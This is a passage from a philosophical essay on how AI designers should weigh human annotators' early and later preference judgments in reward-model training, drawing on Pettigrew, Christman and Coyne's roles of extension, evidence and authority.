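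Months of annotation supply some of this knowledge, such as how often a confident answer contains an invented reference, but they don't show the annotator what happens to people who take the advice. A+ also chooses for A, not for themselves. An annotator who has read 5,000 explanations of compound interest may find the standard one dull and prefer a clever shortcut. On Railton's account, the annotator should ask what they would want for someone new to the subject, and that may be the plain explanation they chose in their first week.

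A rubric can also inform annotators. They might learn from it that a confident tone doesn't predict accuracy, which could change a well-informed person's mind about which answer is better. But learning only that the designer likes hedging would give that person no reason to change their mind unless they also accepted the designer's reason for liking it.

### Weighing past and present selves

Instead of looking for the one judgment that is really the person's, Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves with different values. When making a decision, the person should score each outcome by a weighted average of the values that these selves give it. In simplified form,

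U = Σ α_i U_i

where U_i is the value that self i gives the outcome, and the weights α_i add up to 1. Pettigrew finds few rational limits on the weights. He does suggest giving more weight to selves with whom the present self has a close connection, whether through sacrifices they made, memories and beliefs they share, or values they have in common.

Brandt thought it strange to decide what to do partly on the basis of what you wanted ten years ago, so in effect he gave past selves a weight of zero. Pettigrew disagrees. In one of his examples, Blandine has spent years preparing for a life in music, giving up time with friends to practise and study. Then her values change and she wants to become a physicist. Her earlier self's hard work earned her the place to study physics, so Pettigrew thinks she may reasonably give that self's wishes some weight. He compares her to a young woman who considers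 the wishes of her grandmother, who gave up a great deal for her education.

Annotators seldom make sacrifices like these in their first week. If the connection depends on shared values instead, then the more the training changed the annotator, the less weight the early self would get. Anyone worried about the designer's influence would find that hard to accept. Pettigrew's theory is also about how people should decide for themselves, while a designer uses one person's record to decide how a system will treat others.

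Giving two selves equal weight is also different from giving their comparisons equal weight. Suppose an annotator at first values frank answers 1 unit above soothing ones and later values them 1 unit below, while practice raises β from 0.5 to 2. Averaging the two selves' values gives a difference of 0. But the annotator chooses the frank answer 62% of the time at first and 12% of the time later. With equal numbers of comparisons and equal weights, the frank share is 37% and the fitted reward difference is −0.53. The later self has more influence only because it chooses less randomly. To make the difference 0, the designer would have to weight each early comparison about three times as heavily as each later one. The designer can't work out this correction from the comparisons alone, because they don't separate β from the strength of the annotator's values.

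### Influences on first and later answers

Annotators' first comparisons reflect their upbringing and schooling, and usually the designer's influence too. The interface can matter, as with the Danish travellers who began a survey by simply picking the option on the left. Wording can matter too, and Coyne points to a considerable literature showing that tiny differences in a question can substantially change people's answers. If the designer asks for the "more supportive" reply, an annotator will probably start out with different choices than if the designer asks for the "more useful" one. Some first answers may express no settled view at all, in which case there is no authentic view to preserve.

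Early judgments are arguably still free of one important influence, the accumulated effect of working to the designer's standard. This makes them useful for learning what people think without that standard, but it is no reason to prefer them on a question such as whether a drug dose is correct.

Later judgments benefit from experience, but annotators gain that experience at work, where they also feel pressure to agree. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes someone who values self-direction but joins the police, knowing that recruits nearly always adjust their values to those of their workplace. Annotators who share a rubric, a chat room and a pass mark may adjust their values too, and coherent answers wouldn't rule this out. In *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman objects to theories that count people as autonomous when their desires form an integrated whole,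 because thorough enough conditioning could also produce perfectly coherent desires.

### Would the annotator endorse the change?

To apply Christman's test, a designer could show annotators how their judgments had changed and what probably caused the change, then ask whether they stood by the new ones. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for nudges, which are changes in the way a government or company presents a choice. A nudge passes if the people it influenced are happy with both their decision and the influence once they know how it worked.

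An example from Pettigrew shows a serious flaw in this test. Someone is firmly against adopting a child until the government changes their mind through subliminal messages and emotional blackmail. They adopt and come to love the child. When they learn what the government did, they say they are glad, so the manipulation passes the test. In another paper, on nudges, Pettigrew credits the objection to L. A. Paul and Sunstein, and explains that people in such cases approve only because the nudge changed their values. Asking people which values they would prefer to have doesn't avoid the problem, because that preference often changes too. Similarly, a rubric that made annotators like hedging could also make them glad that they like it.

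A designer who asks annotators only at the end whether they endorse a change in their judgments favours the later judgments. Asking at the start as well would reduce this bias. The designer could describe the changes that annotators commonly go through and ask which ones they would welcome. If they welcome a change beforehand and endorse it afterwards, the later judgments have a strong claim. If they reject it beforehand but endorse it afterwards, the test can't show which judgment to trust, because the early rejection might come from ignorance and the later approval from the training.

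The conditions in which annotators reflect also matter. Christman excludes reflection under intimidation or by people whose education gave them little chance to question what they learned. Annotators whose income depends on agreeing with the designer should therefore answer anonymously, preferably to someone other than the designer. Before answering, they should also see good examples of the kind of output the rubric discourages.

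Even careful reflection can mislead. Christman discusses Jude, the hero of Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who loves his cousin Sue but had a strict Christian upbringing and is still married, though separated. When Jude reflects on his feelings, he mistakes them for a friend's concern. An annotator who believes that good judges are severe might likewise deny liking a warm reply, even though they would be grateful to receive one.

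With these cautions, the test clearly favors the later comparisons of an annotator who has learned to spot invented citations. In the first week, they preferred answers with impressive references, but now they reject answers whose references don't exist. If told that a training exercise had taught them to look references up, they would almost certainly stand by the change. They would probably have welcomed it on the first day too, since they liked the references only because they assumed the references were real. But they might endorse the skill without endorsing everything that came with it, such as an instruction to reject any answer with a single bad reference, however good the rest.

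An annotator who rates hedged answers higher because the rubric requires it is harder to classify. Some such annotators still prefer direct answers and are only following the rule, so their later comparisons shouldn't count as their own view. Others have come to like hedging. On learning that the rubric caused this, one of them might be glad to have stopped trusting confident answers too easily, while another might feel trained to put up with evasive ones. The test would support the first annotator's later judgments and the second's early ones. The answer could also depend on the subject, because Christman's kind of reflection is piecemeal. The same annotator can endorse hedging about a medical prognosis and disown it for a simple physics question.

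Annotators who choose the shorter answer when they are tired would mostly disown those choices after a night's sleep. Pettigrew's discussion of temptation fits this case. He describes Bill, a lifelong atheist who wants a priest on his deathbed because he is terrified. Pettigrew suggests that Bill still has his old values, but that fear has interfered with how they normally guide his actions. Brenda, by contrast, finds God after standing for days before Michelangelo's *Pietà*, and is then fatally injured in a car accident on her way home. Her conversion also comes late in life, but her values have really changed, so calling a priest expresses them.

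An annotator may start choosing short answers in the last hour of a shift because they are tired, or because they have noticed, after reading many long ones, how much padding they used to accept. Asking them again the next morning would help distinguish these causes. If fatigue was the cause, the designer should favour rested judgments over tired ones, and a rested judgment from the sixth month may be as good as one from the first.

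### Three roles for annotators

Whether a judgment is authentic matters only if the designer wants annotators' own views. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators, which are extension, evidence and authority. As extensions of the designer, they apply the designer's judgment to cases the designer has no time for, and the designer may overrule them. As sources of evidence, they give the designer reason to believe something about the facts or about what a community thinks. As authorities, they decide on behalf of the population, and their decisions give the designer a reason to act even if the designer disagrees or the question has no correct answer.

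Coyne applies these roles to selecting, instructing and checking annotators, and to how designers combine their answers. He doesn't discuss when annotators made their judgments, so the weights in this table are an inference from his paper.

| Role | Judgments that deserve more weight | How the designer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Later ones that follow the current rubric | Compare them with the designer's own |
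| Evidence about facts | Those from periods when the annotator was accurate | Plant errors chosen by independent experts |
| Evidence about a community's views | Those from before training made the group untypical | Compare them with a survey of the community |
| Authority | Those the designer did not steer, whether early or late | Confirm that the group is still representative |

When the annotators' job is to extend the designer's judgment, an early disagreement is just a wrong guess about what the designer would have chosen. Authenticity doesn't matter, and skill matters only if it is skill at applying the current standard. If the designer rewrites the rubric in the fourth month, even excellent work from the third should count for somewhat less. Coyne allows an exception when the designer wants to follow some other standard, such as the facts or public opinion. The designer should then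 judge annotators by how well they track that standard.

When a judgment is evidence about a fact, its date matters only as a clue to its accuracy. Suppose an annotator picks the correct answer in 60% of test pairs with planted errors in the first month, 90% in the third and 75% in the sixth. Log-odds weighting gives votes from these months weights of 0.41, 2.20 and 1.10, so the third month's votes count most. The designer also needs outside experts to choose the errors, because on some questions designers know no more than annotators. Coyne's example is whether a model has given the right dose of a medicine.

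Evidence about a community can come from people who are good at detecting its views or from a representative sample of its members. Good detectors may improve with experience, and the designer can weight their judgments by how well they predict survey results. Training is more likely to make a representative sample less representative. If 60% of the sample find a phrase offensive before training and 90% do after learning a strict rubric, the 60% is the better estimate of public opinion. Coyne recommends passing such a percentage to the reward model instead of the majority verdict, because the disagreement is part of what the designer wants to measure.

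Authority is the role closest to the idea of protecting annotators' own judgments. But Coyne thinks that being an annotator does not by itself give one person authority. To have authority, the annotators must be a random or representative group, a kind of "mini-legislature", and the designer probably has to consent to their decisions. Choosing people who agree with the designer, calibrating them with worked examples or overruling them removes the independence their authority depends on.

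Treating annotators as representatives favours the judgments they make before rubric training, though not necessarily their first impressions. Legislators debate before they vote, and annotators could likewise spend several weeks hearing arguments from different sides. The judgments they made afterwards would have the better claim, provided the designer had not steered the discussion. Representatives should also have equal influence, so the designer should give each annotator the same total weight, however many comparisons they made.

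Coyne regards a mixture of extension and authority as inconsistent, and splitting the weight between early and later judgments does not make it consistent. The annotator chose frank answers 70% of the time early on and 30% later, and giving both sets of judgments the same weight produced a reward model that scored frank and soothing answers equally. If the designer wanted soothing answers and the public wanted frank ones, that model would match neither preference.

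### Separate weights for separate qualities

Coyne mainly advises splitting annotation into separate qualities and choosing the role that suits each. He recommends extension for style, evidence about facts for accuracy, evidence about community views for offensiveness, and authority for political controversies, such as whether a model should take a position on who won the 2020 US election. Even a single word in a rubric, such as "helpfulness", may need splitting because it includes correctness, coherence, complexity and length.

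Suppose a novelist asks an assistant for an opinion of their manuscript. Whether the criticism is accurate is a factual question, so the designer should favour whichever judgments pass an independent check. How warmly to phrase it is a matter of style, so later judgments under the designer's rubric can take priority. Whether the assistant should ever hold back an honest opinion that someone has asked for is more contested, and a representative group could reasonably decide it. An overall preference between a frank answer and a soothing one combines all three questions, which is one reason no single rule about early and later comparisons suits it.

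Coyne acknowledges that separate training processes require more computing, but he cites evidence that judgments of separate aspects work better than overall ones. The designer still has to combine the results. If the frank answer scores 0.6 higher on accuracy and the soothing one scores 0.8 higher on tone, the soothing answer leads by 0.2 when the scores are added, but the frank answer leads by 0.4 when accuracy is counted twice. Coyne replies that any single reward already contains such a trade-off. He suggests that designers ask who should settle it, which is again a choice between extension, evidence and authority.

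### Designers who apply their own values

A designer might object that it is fine to train a system on the designer's own values, so annotators' original views need no protection. Coyne takes this seriously because companies have an interest in their reputation, and perhaps in free speech, when the public uses their models. He thinks these interests support extension fairly strongly for style and helpfulness, and to some degree elsewhere. Extension also keeps responsibility with the developers, who might otherwise blame annotators for a harmful answer. But it lets a few people make decisions that affect many, which Coyne warns can be elitist and paternalistic.

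The objection works best when designers are open about whose standard they use. Coyne uses "misattribution" for public descriptions of training that don't match how it was done, and warns that companies could use them to shift responsibility to others. Weighting can cause misattribution even if no one changes an answer. Suppose a company recruits 1,000 representative people, trains them with its rubric, drops their judgments from before the training, and advertises a model that reflects what the public wants. The advertisement makes dropping the early judgments misleading, though it would be sensible if the company had said it was applying its own standard.

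Annotators also need to be told honestly whose values their judgments should reflect. Ouyang and colleagues stated openly that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences. Yet Coyne notes that some of their instructions told annotators to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without making clear whether to use the company's sense of those words, the community's or the annotators' own. If annotators answer in a mixture of these senses, the designer cannot work out which sense each answer used by changing the weights later.

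Openness doesn't entitle designers to decide everything. On politically controversial questions, where reasonable people disagree and the answer affects the wider community, Coyne thinks developers would act more responsibly by seeking binding input from that community than by enacting their own views.
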